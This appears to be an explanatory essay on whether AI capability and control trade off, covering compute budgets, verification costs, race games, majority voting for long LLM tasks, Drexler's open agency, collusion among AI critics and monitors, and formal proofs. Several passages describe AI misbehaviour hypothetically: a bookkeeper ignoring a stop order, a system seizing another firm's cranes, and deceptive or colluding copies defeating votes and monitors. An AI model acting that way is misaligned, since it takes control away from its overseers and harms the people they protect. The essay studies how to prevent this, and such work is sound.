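Computing power is another shared budget. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a company that spends 50% of its computing power on making its AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. If the company raises the safety share to 20%, it must take 15 percentage points from the other two uses, and its safety knowledge grows only 1.5 times as fast because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

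Cutting capability research can also slow progress less than proportionally. Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the share of computing used for capability research lengthens this period from 18 months to 22.1, rather than doubling it to 36, because the company's stock of chips keeps growing and quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress. These numbers come from Gan's assumptions and do not describe any real company.

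Cheaper computing would enlarge the budget, but the company might spend all of the increase on performance. According to the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing. Some controls, such as a program that blocks every payment above $100, need almost no computing power.

### Abilities that are both useful and dangerous

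A locksmith who can open a customer's front door can also open a stranger's, and no training could remove one ability and keep the other, because they are the same ability. Young thinks chemistry is like this, because the knowledge that helps a chemist plan a useful synthesis also applies to dangerous compounds. Persuasive writing may be similar, since a writer who can guess what readers believe and what objections they will raise can use that skill to inform or manipulate them.

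When the same ability has both harmful and legitimate uses, removing the danger from the model also removes the useful ability. But a control outside the model can still block harmful uses while allowing legitimate ones. A locksmith can ask for proof of address before opening a door, and an AI developer can release an ability only to vetted users, as some did in 2026. The system then keeps its full capability, but some legitimate users have to wait for vetting or are denied access because they fail it.

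### The cost of checking

Suppose a lawyer needs D hours to draft a contract and V hours to check one that an AI system has drafted. If a fraction p of the drafts pass and she writes the others herself, each contract takes her V + (1 − p)D hours on average. The system saves her time only if this is less than D, which means V < pD. With D = 10 and p = 0.8, it saves time only if checking takes less than 8 hours. If checking takes 9 hours, she spends 11 hours per contract on average, one more than she would without the system. She could save all 10 hours by skipping the checks, but one contract in five would then be faulty, so she has to choose between checking the drafts and saving time.

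Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this problem to spread. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time. They say chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code were widely adopted first because users could judge the output in seconds. Agents that carry out longer tasks are harder to check, and a firm may profit from deploying them unchecked while other people bear much of the risk.

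They conclude that society's capacity to verify results caps the value it gets from AI. For example, if an agent writes 400 reports a day and the staff can check 50, the firm can responsibly use only 50. Doubling the agent's speed would not change that number. Halving the time each check takes would raise it to 100, so in this case better control increases the capability the firm can use.

The cap is looser for work that a simple program can check, such as formal proofs. For other tasks, a firm might use a second AI system to check the work, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the second system may share the first one's blind spots and give people false confidence.

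### Rivals who do not pay

If control added the same expense and delay for every firm, none would fall behind because of it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a game in which two firms divide a market in proportion to their speed. Being careful costs money and slows a firm down, but a careless firm may lose everything in a disaster. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the market is worth 12, carelessness doubles a firm's speed and being careful costs 1. The table gives a firm's expected profit.

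| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 5 | 3 |
| Firm is careless, 25% risk of disaster | 6 | 4.5 |
| Firm is careless, 60% risk of disaster | 3.2 | 2.4 |

At a 25% risk, each firm does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so both are careless and earn 4.5, although both would earn 5 if they were both careful. At a 60% risk, each firm does better by being careful, again whatever its rival does.

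In this game, a disaster ruins only the careless firm. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that a disaster ends both firms' profits, and they find a similar pattern. The firms race when the hazard is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

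Gan compares three companies that race through the period described above in 18 months with the same companies under a common rule, which would stretch the period to 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption, because Gan set the strength of the rivalry so that the companies would choose the matching level of research. The 69 months depends on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan's comparison between one company slowing down and all of them slowing down is more informative. If a single company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone.

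Some evidence also comes from people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a race in which a safe choice moved a player 1 step forward and an unsafe choice 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned the player more immediately but increased their own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and falling behind tended to have the same effect. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

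### The order of discoveries

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2023) describes a difficulty that would remain even if capability and control rose together. He argues that researchers have to understand how an AI system works inside in order to align it. He predicts that they will find an inefficient, error-prone tangle, and that whatever helps them untangle it will also make the system more capable. He guesses that the first big gains in capability will come before the first big gains in alignment, so alignment will always be catching up.

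Suppose that in year 3 this research shows how to make a system more powerful, and in year 5 it shows how to align that system. A developer who waits until year 5 gets both benefits, but one who uses the first discovery immediately runs a more powerful system for two years without knowing how to align it. Keeping control therefore requires a two-year delay, and a rival who has read the same research may not wait. Soares doubts that developers will get the order right, and would rather they stopped entirely than paused to do more alignment research.

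One reply is that some forms of control do not require understanding a system's internal workings. A cap on payments or a required signature gives people some control and teaches developers little about building a stronger model. People have also chosen the order in which to pursue discoveries. The Wright brothers tested more than 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which improved their gliders' performance. By the end of 1902 they had made about a thousand glides and could steer in all three axes, and they added an engine only after that.

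But the Wrights could learn from a bad landing and try again. Soares argues that an AI system able to overpower people would have to work the first time, and that testing it before it had that ability might not show how it would behave afterward. The reply therefore holds only to the extent that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

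## How a reliable whole can be built from unreliable parts

Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that a large system can be as reliable as a small one, even though it has more parts that can fail, provided that those parts meet certain conditions. This result is the main theoretical support for the view that a system need not become proportionally harder to assure as it grows.

### Errors along a chain

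Suppose a task has n steps, each correct with probability p, and errors are independent. If any error ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time, a 100-step task about 37% and a 1,000-step task about 0.004%. To finish a million steps 95% of the time, a system could make only about one error in 20 million steps.

This is too pessimistic for many tasks, because people notice and repair some errors, and a report with one misspelling is still usable. But errors that nobody repairs can destroy information completely. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann's 1952 lectures (published in 1956), considers a machine that stores a single yes or no by copying it repeatedly. If each copy goes wrong with probability ε, the answer is still right after s copies with probability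 ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. For ε = 0.005, that is 68% after 100 copies and 50.002% after 1,000, hardly better than tossing a coin.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann's first remedy was to build three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs to a component that goes with the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 0.01, this is only 0.0003. However, the majority component is also unreliable. If it errs with probability ε, the error of the whole arrangement is

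η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The result's error rate is never less than ε, the error rate of a single component, because the result can't be more reliable than the last component it passes through. Redundancy, in the form of repeated majority votes, can still stop errors from building up as the calculation goes on, but only if ε is below 1/6. The error rate then settles at a fixed level, which is about 11% for ε = 0.08. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate climbs to 50% however many votes there are.

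The threshold of 1/6 applies to the best case, in which all three inputs should carry the same message. Components in a real circuit also combine different messages, and one wrong message can spoil the output. Von Neumann's construction for any circuit needed an error rate below 0.73%, and it roughly triples the number of components for each further step in the calculation. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many components as the original circuit, which he noted was more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

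His second design needs far fewer components. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. After each operation, further components shuffle and compare the bundle's wires to bring it closer to having all or none of them carry a signal. The design works if components err less than about 1.07% of the time. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance that an operation fails is about 3% with 1,000 wires per bundle and a few in 10 billion with 10,000.

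Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles a quarter larger, at 17,500 wires, would make errors 1,600 times rarer. Even basic reliability therefore took a great many wires, but increasing it took relatively few more. He thought it plausible that the bundles would need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, though he did not prove it.

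Von Neumann also considered the design impractical with the technology of his day. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Later theory also emphasized redundancy. Gács (1986) writes that reliable computation with unreliable components must use massive parallelism, and that stored information decays unless the system actively maintains it.

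### Voting until one answer leads by k

Language models have an advantage over von Neumann's circuits because an ordinary program can count their votes with almost no errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divide a task into single steps and ask a model for each step's answer repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other.

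To see how well this works, suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Take k = 2 and the votes right, wrong, right, right, which have probability p³(1 − p). Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer two votes ahead and has probability p(1 − p)³. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))² times as likely as the second. Every sequence that ends in a right decision has a mirror image like this, and for a lead of k it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The probability that the vote settles on the right answer is therefore

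1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead makes the odds 99 times better.

| Lead k | Wrong decisions per step | Chance of finishing a million steps | Chance of finishing a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | almost 0 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99.0% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 90% |
| 6 | 1 in 940 billion | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

A developer who wants a 95% chance of success therefore needs k = 4 for a million steps and k = 6 for a billion. For a long task of s steps, this target requires the smallest whole number k that is at least ln(19.5s)/ln 99. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making the task a thousand times longer adds only about 1.5 to k before rounding.

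Reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average. At p = 0.99, this is 4.1 votes per step for the million-step task and 6.1 for the billion-step task. The longer task has 1,000 times as many steps and needs 1,500 times as many votes, so total votes grow faster than the number of steps, but votes per step rise only by half. Votes on the same step can run in parallel, so the extra votes need not cause much delay.

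In this example, control raises usable capability. A firm that requires a 95% chance of success could trust the model with a task of only 5 steps if it used one answer per step, but a million steps if it used about four.

Less accurate models need many more votes. The next table shows what a million-step task would require at the same 95% target.

| Chance that one answer is right | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
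|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 420 | 21,000 |

At 50% or below, no lead is large enough. This threshold is much less strict than von Neumann's because the formula ignores errors in counting the votes.

Checking small parts matters as much as having copies. At p = 0.99, a run of 1,000 steps is entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts. A developer who compared only complete runs would need about 46,000 runs, or 46 million steps, to get two correct ones. With voting after each step at k = 3, the same task succeeds with probability 99.9% and takes about 3,060 answers.

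### Steps that nobody has planned

Meyerson and colleagues assume that someone has already divided the task into steps. They distinguish devising a plan from carrying it out, and their system voted only on how to carry it out. If, for example, a firm's plans are right 80% of the time, perfect execution can't raise its success rate above 80%.

Voting on plans is harder, partly because two good plans may be worded differently. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying long numbers, Meyerson and colleagues also had agents propose ways to divide the problem and vote on them. They call the results promising, but leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this way, or would take too much computing to divide.

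The steps must also have answers that can be compared. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, requires each step to have one correct output that somebody can determine objectively. Adding up a column of figures meets this requirement, but deciding whether to settle a lawsuit probably does not.

### Errors that copies share

Voting also works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. The right answer can win with only 40% of the votes if three wrong answers get 20% each. But if a wrong answer is the most likely, voting tends to select it.

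Suppose that at one step in 100,000, the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. A million-step task then has about ten such steps. At each of them, a vote with k = 4 is right only 16% of the time, and one with k = 6 only 8%, so raising k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With k = 4, the chance of getting all ten steps right is about 1 in 70 million, whereas a developer who assumed that p = 0.99 at every step would have expected the whole task to succeed 99% of the time.

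The developer could easily miss the problem, because these ten steps lower the model's average accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The 95% target requires such steps to be rarer than about one in 20 million. To establish this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the developer would have to test about 60 million steps with known answers and find no such step among them. Voting can make chance errors very rare with little extra computation, but the developer must still show that shared errors are just as rare.

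Patel and colleagues assume that errors are independent and justify this by giving each run a different random seed and varying how random its answers are. That changes which of its possible answers a model gives, but not what the model has learned. If a model has learned an outdated tax rate, most of its copies will probably use it. Using different models may help, but they can share errors if they learned from the same sources. In an experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written programs can share errors too.

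Von Neumann called his assumption that errors are independent unrealistic. He shuffled the wires in each bundle partly because a circuit that feeds its output back into itself may preserve and repeat a mistake. In the million-step run by Meyerson and colleagues, one step took 18 rounds of voting, which would be extraordinarily unlikely if every step had the same small, independent error rate. They discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since a confused model often produces both, and suggested rewording the question between votes. These measures help more with errors caused by a particular wording than with errors caused by something false the model has learned.

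### Checks that overlap

Another way to catch errors is to have agents check different but overlapping parts of a task. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (June 2026), Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik model a task as a large set of connected claims, each true or false. Some agents judge single claims and others test groups of them.

One of their examples is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Steps 1 and 2 write the numbers as 2k and 2j. Step 3 adds them and gets 2(k + j + 1), when it should get 2(k + j). Step 4 concludes that the sum is even. The agents assigned to steps 1 and 2 find them correct, while those assigned to steps 3 and 4 give no verdict. Three other agents test groups of steps:

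- Steps 1 and 4 pass together, so step 4 is correct.
- Steps 1, 2 and 3 fail together. Since steps 1 and 2 are correct, the error must be in step 3.
- The test of steps 2, 3 and 4 runs out of time and adds nothing.

The agents find the error even though the one assigned to step 3 gave no verdict. If the agent assigned to step 2 had also given no verdict, they could not have worked out from the failed test whether step 2 or step 3 was wrong. Exchanging the same messages again would not have helped, but a new test of steps 1 and 2 would have. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call a group of claims that the existing tests can't resolve a *certificate-stopping set*. They prove that adding the right tests can eliminate all such sets up to a chosen size.

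These networks have thresholds too. In one simplified case, each claim appears in three tests, and each test shows whether the number of true claims among six is odd or even. If no tests or messages fail, a large random network resolves nearly all the claims as long as fewer than about 43% start without a verdict. It needs half as many tests as claims, so a million claims require 500,000 tests, while testing every pair would take about 500 billion. The number of tests can therefore grow in proportion to the number of claims, but the proof requires each claim to have few connections and the network to have few short loops.

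Where failures occur matters as well as how many there are. In the same kind of network, with 40% of the claims starting without a verdict, losing 10% of the messages leaves 33% of the claims unresolved. If 10% of the tests time out instead, only 15% remain unresolved. In this case, if both repairs cost the same and a developer can afford only one, it would be better to fix the message loss.

However, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik assume that an agent may give no verdict, but that any verdict it gives is correct. Their model also excludes failures with a common cause. They note that the theory does not cover cases where the code is wrong but passes every software test. Their results therefore show how a network can make up for missing verdicts, but not how it can deal with shared errors.

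### Why reliability is not yet control

Suppose an AI bookkeeper is paying a million invoices without a mistake. Halfway through, its supervisor discovers that the invoices are fraudulent and orders it to stop. If it pays the rest anyway, it has done its task with perfect reliability, but the supervisor has no control over it. The voting formula gives the chance that the bookkeeper pays each invoice correctly and doesn't measure whether it will stop when ordered.

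Dividing the work into steps can make control easier. An ordinary program can check for a stop order before each step, so that the order takes effect within one step. Meyerson and colleagues also expect agents that each see only a small part of the task to be easier to confine and audit, and less able to collude. They think small models, which they consider less dangerous, could do most of the work. Their experiment tested the accuracy of the steps, not these benefits.

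Limits on single steps do not always limit the whole. This applies to the judge that Melo and colleagues propose, which approves outputs one at a time. Similarly, an agent that may pay at most $100 at a time can still send $100,000 in 1,000 payments unless there is also a cap on the total.

The mathematics of voting also treats errors as accidents. Patel and colleagues say they regard models' errors as "incorrect but not adversarial". If f copies deliberately give the same false answer, the honest copies can be sure of outvoting them only if there are at least 2f + 1 copies in total and the vote counter is trusted. Without a trusted counter, components that must reach agreement among themselves generally need 3f + 1, or 31 components to withstand 10 bad ones. Both formulas require a limit on the number of bad copies. If all the copies come from one model that has learned to deceive its operators,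 all of them may be bad at once, and adding more copies would not help.

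## Proposals to secure control through structure

Eric Drexler proposes dividing work among AI systems in a way meant to be safe even if any one of them might be deceptive. Other researchers want AI systems to supply a mathematical proof with their work, so that nobody has to trust the system that produced it. Both proposals rely on people being able to check work they could not have done themselves.

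### AI as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) tried to replace the usual picture of a superintelligence as a single mind that has its own goals. He expected developers to build more and more AI *services*, systems that each perform some task for somebody, until together they could do almost anything. He called this *comprehensive AI services*. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he had described services as tasks done "in bounded time with bounded resources".

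On this view, a collection of specialised services can be generally intelligent because it includes services that develop new ones. If a law firm needs contracts translated from Welsh into Korean and no system can do it, the development services design, train and test one that can. The collection gains a skill without any system rewriting itself. Developers can also build agents this way, but progress does not depend on agents.

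Translation is one of Drexler's examples of a safe service. A system that knows chemistry will translate chemistry textbooks better, but however much it knows, it still only translates text. Drexler infers that a system's knowledge can grow without its task expanding. He leaves open how many other tasks are like this, and he warns that the same broad knowledge could create enormous risks if used by autonomous corporations pursuing unlimited profit.

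He also considers a worse case, in which the only systems able to build advanced AI are ones that nobody trusts. The developers would go back to an earlier, harmless version and develop it again in many variants, which would compete to write the shortest program that can learn a range of skills, such as translation, theorem proving and spacecraft design. Knowledge of people or of the outside world would make the program longer, so the competition would remove that knowledge, along with any basis for a harmful plan. The result would be a compact learner that developers could train for particular tasks. This argument covers only what the program contains at the start, and later training data could still teach it undesirable behaviour.

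### Building a factory with an open agency

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler described how people could organise such systems for large projects. An *open agency* divides planning, criticism, action and monitoring among separate systems and leaves the main decisions to people. Building a factory is one of his examples. With invented details, it might go like this:

1. A company gives several AI models the same request for a battery factory that costs at most £200 million and opens within three years. They produce twelve plans.
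2. Other models look for faults in the plans. One finds that the cheapest plan takes cooling water from a river that runs low every August.
3. The company's managers compare the remaining plans with the help of AI advisers and choose one. They could also reject them all and ask for more.
4. Specialised systems carry out the plan in small pieces. One has £4 million and six weeks to buy steel, and has no authority to sign any other contract.
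5. Separate systems compare invoices and site photographs with the plan and report to the managers. When the foundations fall a month behind, the managers revise the schedule.

In this arrangement, changing the plan is an ordinary part of the work. The steel buyer has no plan of its own, so it has no reason to resist when the managers change theirs.

Drexler stresses that the architecture describes roles, not the systems that fill them, and he thinks an arbitrarily capable model could fill any role. A better planner gives the managers better options, and a better critic finds more faults. He does not recommend the architecture for every task. Driving a car, for example, needs fast decisions by one driver, and a single agent may do it efficiently and safely.

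He later developed these ideas in a series of articles over two years. The synthesis of the series, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares the arrangement to the human organisations that sent spacecraft to the Moon, although nobody in them understood everything. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, described the result as a shift from thinking about singular systems to thinking about an ecology.

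The comparison with NASA supports the claim that organisations can achieve more than any member could alone, but it is weaker support for the claim that people would stay in charge of members far more capable than themselves. NASA's managers could follow an engineer's explanation of a fault, whereas Drexler has to assume that managers with AI advisers could follow explanations of plans beyond any human engineer's ability.

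### Why a bounded task might not lead to power-seeking

Drexler argues that a task with a fixed amount, deadline and budget gives even a superintelligent system no reason to seek power. A system that must deliver 400 tonnes of steel by 1 June for at most £4 million has finished once the steel arrives, whereas one whose goal is to make as many batteries as possible always has a use for another factory. Drexler relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Writers often cite the thesis to show that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, but it equally allows for one whose only goal is to deliver some steel.

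The argument depends on how people score the task. Suppose the delivery is worth £5 million and the system expects to succeed with probability 98%. Taking over another firm's cranes would raise this to 99.9%, an expected gain of £95,000. If only the delivery counts towards its score, the system will take the cranes, even though the task has a deadline and a definite end. It will leave them alone if the takeover would do £200,000 of damage and its score includes that damage.

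In the synthesis, Drexler writes that optimisation means minimising the use of resources. A commenter on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* called this "flatly false", because a salesman optimises by selling as much as possible. Drexler's claim holds for tasks that penalise resource use and side effects, so someone has to think of the important side effects beforehand.

It also matters whether the system is really pursuing the task it was given. Drexler, in *The Resource Frame*, argues that animals value their own survival because evolution selected for survival, whereas developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks. He concludes that training does not produce a basic drive to survive by default. But he accepts that models can learn to imitate people who want power or survival, and that some ways of training or using models could produce persistent goals. He considers such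 behaviour easier to correct than a basic drive. This is plausible for behaviour that developers have noticed, but less so for a goal that a model conceals.

Drexler's opponents claim that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous. He points out that one kind of architecture that stays steerable would refute them, so he does not have to show that every capable system is safe. This fairly answers the claim that more capability necessarily means less control. But somebody still has to produce the example, and human organisations and today's AI products are not examples of a steerable superintelligence.

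As a commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected, developers can also set deadlines and budgets for a single agent, and a plan that a system writes for people to read may still be deceptive. The more distinctive part of Drexler's proposal is therefore that other systems check the plan and its execution.

### Why the parts might not collude

The checks would fail if the planners, critics and monitors worked together against the people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) repeats an argument from his 2019 report that developers can readily prevent this. Collusion is harder among many different systems that have opposed tasks, few channels between them and few repeated dealings, particularly if it needs every system's cooperation or a single defector can expose it.

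Repeated dealings matter because a critic might approve a bad plan today in return for a favour tomorrow. Drexler would use models that do not change or remember earlier cases, so they could not keep such a bargain. He argues that most of these measures are worth taking anyway, since varied planners give better options and varied critics catch more mistakes. If he is right, developers would get much of the protection just by pursuing quality.

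Suppose each of ten critics would join a plot with probability one half, independently of the others, and any one of them could expose it. The chance that all ten join is 1 in 1,024. But if there is a 5% chance that shared training has given all ten the same hidden aim, the plot succeeds at least 5% of the time. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on models that differ in ways relevant to deception. He argues that developers can create these differences by varying the models' training and information, but he does not measure how large the differences would be.

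*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, notes that he says little about the trend towards very large models that only a few companies can afford to build. If that trend continues, companies may have fewer independent models to choose from.

Removing memory may also reduce capability. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler expects lasting knowledge and skills to become valuable as AI systems take on more complex work. A monitor that remembers three years of construction will probably notice more than one that starts fresh each morning, but it also has more opportunity to bargain with the builders. Developers could replace private memories with shared records that people can inspect, though these would preserve only what somebody writes down.

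Even an honest critic helps only if people can tell that it is right. If two models give conflicting answers about whether the river runs low in August, the managers can check the river's records, but they may have no way to decide between conflicting answers about a chemical process that no human understands. Mathematical proof can settle some disagreements of this kind.

### Outputs that come with proofs

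Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 1,000,000,016,000,000,063 by trying odd numbers in turn takes about 500 million divisions, but checking that they are 1,000,000,007 and 1,000,000,009 takes one multiplication. The check is just as reliable when the numbers come from someone untrustworthy.

A formal proof works in a similar way. It is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. The checker goes through the list and rejects the proof if any line breaks the rules. How the prover found the proof doesn't affect the check, so a more capable prover does not require a more capable checker, though longer proofs take more work to check. If the checker is correct, it will reject any invalid proof, even one from a deceptive superintelligence. The checker can be a small program, so people can examine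 it closely.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step. Drexler expects AI systems to produce more and more software together with proofs that it works. He compares the result to winning or losing a game of Go, because the proof either passes or fails. Developers can use this result to train a model as well as to check it.

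*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea from mathematics and software to an AI system's effects on the world. Its framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise of no harm.

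Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a pressure vessel in the battery factory. Under the specification, the pressure must never exceed 10 bar. In the world model, the pressure rises by at most 0.3 bar per second, the controller gets a reading every 2 seconds, and a relief valve takes 3 seconds to open, after which the pressure falls. The controller opens the valve whenever it reads 8 bar or more. In the worst case, the pressure reaches 8 bar just after a reading and rises for another 5 seconds, to 9.5 bar. The controller therefore meets the specification, no matter how complicated the AI system that designed it is.

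The framework is a research programme whose parts have reached different stages. Proof checkers are established tools, and AI systems are becoming better at finding proofs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop methods of this kind. World models are much harder to build. Engineers can write one for a pressure vessel, but nobody has one for a city or a human body that is detailed enough to prove that an arbitrary plan is safe.

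### What a proof does not cover

If a new chemical makes the pressure rise by 0.5 bar per second, the pressure can reach 10.5 bar. The proof is still valid, but its world model no longer describes the vessel. If the valve releases poisonous gas into the street, the controller may hurt people while still meeting its specification, which covers only pressure. AlphaProof similarly depended on people, who translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslation could have led to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

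Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that these gaps rule out strong guarantees against the AI risks that worry people most. He points out that proofs are about symbols, which match the physical world only approximately. Many of the worst risks involve biology or human behaviour, which are too complex to model accurately enough. Even with a perfect model, people would need accurate measurements of the situation they apply it to. They would also have to keep inspecting the real equipment, because a proof about a design does not show that a machine matches it.

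A proof could show that a DNA synthesizer's software refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but proving that the synthesizer never makes anything harmful would require a model of what each possible sequence does inside a living body.

Supporters of proofs can reply that a world model can be inexact as long as it includes the worst case. Engineers take this approach when they design a bridge for more weight than they expect it to carry. If the valve's designers assume that the pressure could rise by 0.5 bar per second, they can have the valve open at 7 bar, which limits the pressure to 9.5 bar. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two differ. But opening the valve at a lower pressure interrupts production more often, so safety tends to require giving up more output when the model is less accurate.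 For a task such as improving public health, the worst case that researchers can't exclude may be so bad that no useful plan can be proved safe.

Dickson's criticism therefore implies that proofs can secure control for only some kinds of work. It is weaker for software, where the world model may only need to describe a computer, and for machines designed to behave simply.

### Whether one part contains the whole problem

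Soares objects that splitting an AI system into services leads to one of two failures. Either the parts lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful and can't do the work that matters, or one part has it and people face the entire alignment problem within that part. He thinks such proposals try to avoid the central problem instead of solving it.

Drexler replies that he never assumed the parts would be limited in intelligence. He argues that collusion among highly intelligent systems is fragile under conditions that developers can easily create. He therefore accepts that one part may be as capable as the system Soares fears, but denies that people would have to rely on its goals. This reply is good if the planner can affect the world only through plans that others can check, but poor if a plan contains a flaw that only the planner can see or if the planner can persuade the people who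 read its plans.

Dalrymple thinks the dangerous ability lies in the system that searches for engineering solutions, and he would direct that system with formal specifications. He accepts that this avoids the central problem if that problem is building a system humanity could defer to forever. He sees his approach as a compromise while theory is not advanced enough, and expects people to need something more ambitious in the long run.

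Separating plans from action is also difficult because a plan often can't cover every situation that might arise. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so a written plan that covered every possible reply to the next ten moves would need about 30¹⁰, or 590 trillion, branches. A useful chess system must instead think again after each move, so it has to stay involved while the plan is carried out. The managers in the factory example can revise the plan every week, but during a cyberattack the thinking has to happen in seconds, and a system that does it is hard to distinguish from an agent.

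Soares also argues that systems that can complete long tasks tend to behave as if they want things, because they must keep returning to their target when obstacles appear. In the discussion of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he agrees that language models do not show preferences that stay coherent over time unless developers set them up to, but he doesn't think this contradicts his view. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the website for his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses doubt that a mind could match humanity's large-scale achievements without some tenacity.

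But the same page credits humanity's achievements to tenacious institutions as well as individuals. An institution can persist for decades even if each of its contractors leaves after a fixed deadline. In an open agency, the persistence could come from the managers, who order a new plan whenever the old one fails. The argument against Drexler grows stronger as the managers hand over more of those decisions.

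### Overseeing the parts and overseeing the whole

The AI researcher John Wentworth doubts that safety carries over from the parts of a system to the whole. An engineer can understand every transistor and connection in a computer without understanding a neural network that runs on it. A supervisor could confirm that each logic gate had worked correctly while the computer ran a malicious program. Dividing a task into tiny pieces makes each piece easier to check but leaves more to understand about how the pieces combine.

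Some properties carry over from the parts to the whole. If ten machines each draw at most 2 megawatts, together they draw at most 20, whatever they are doing. Correctness can also carry over, as the voting formula shows, when each step has a right answer and the plan that connects the steps is sound. But systems can harm the public together even when none does so alone. One might buy all the local warehouses and another all the lorries, each within its budget, leaving a town without food deliveries in a way that no check of a single purchase would reveal.

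An open agency partly addresses this objection, because its critics examine whole plans and its monitors follow the whole project. Its parts can also be large. A system that plans a power supply is more like a department than a transistor, and people can specify in some detail what one department should receive from another. If these connections are few and clear, the monitors have fewer unexpected combinations to look for. They still have to recognise the harmful ones, and only very capable monitors could do that in a project that no human fully understands.

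Wentworth allows that a group of aligned and highly capable agents might remain safe, since each could foresee how its actions would affect the whole system. Agents with limited abilities are easier to check but could not foresee these effects, so developers face a choice that isn't apparent in the factory example. Drexler hopes to avoid the choice by having capable agents check each other, which again raises the question of whether they would collude.

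### Competition from autonomous systems

Even if a structure secured control, systems without it might outcompete those that had it. Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, compares "tool" AIs, which only supply information or advice, with agents that act by themselves. He expects agents to outcompete tools because they do not have to wait for people to approve each action, and because they can become more intelligent by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

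A system that chooses its own experiments can need far fewer of them. Suppose a material cracks above some temperature between 1 and 1,000 degrees. A system that chooses each test based on earlier results can halve the remaining range every time and find the limit to the nearest degree in 10 tests. A system that receives results for different temperatures in random order needs about 670 on average.

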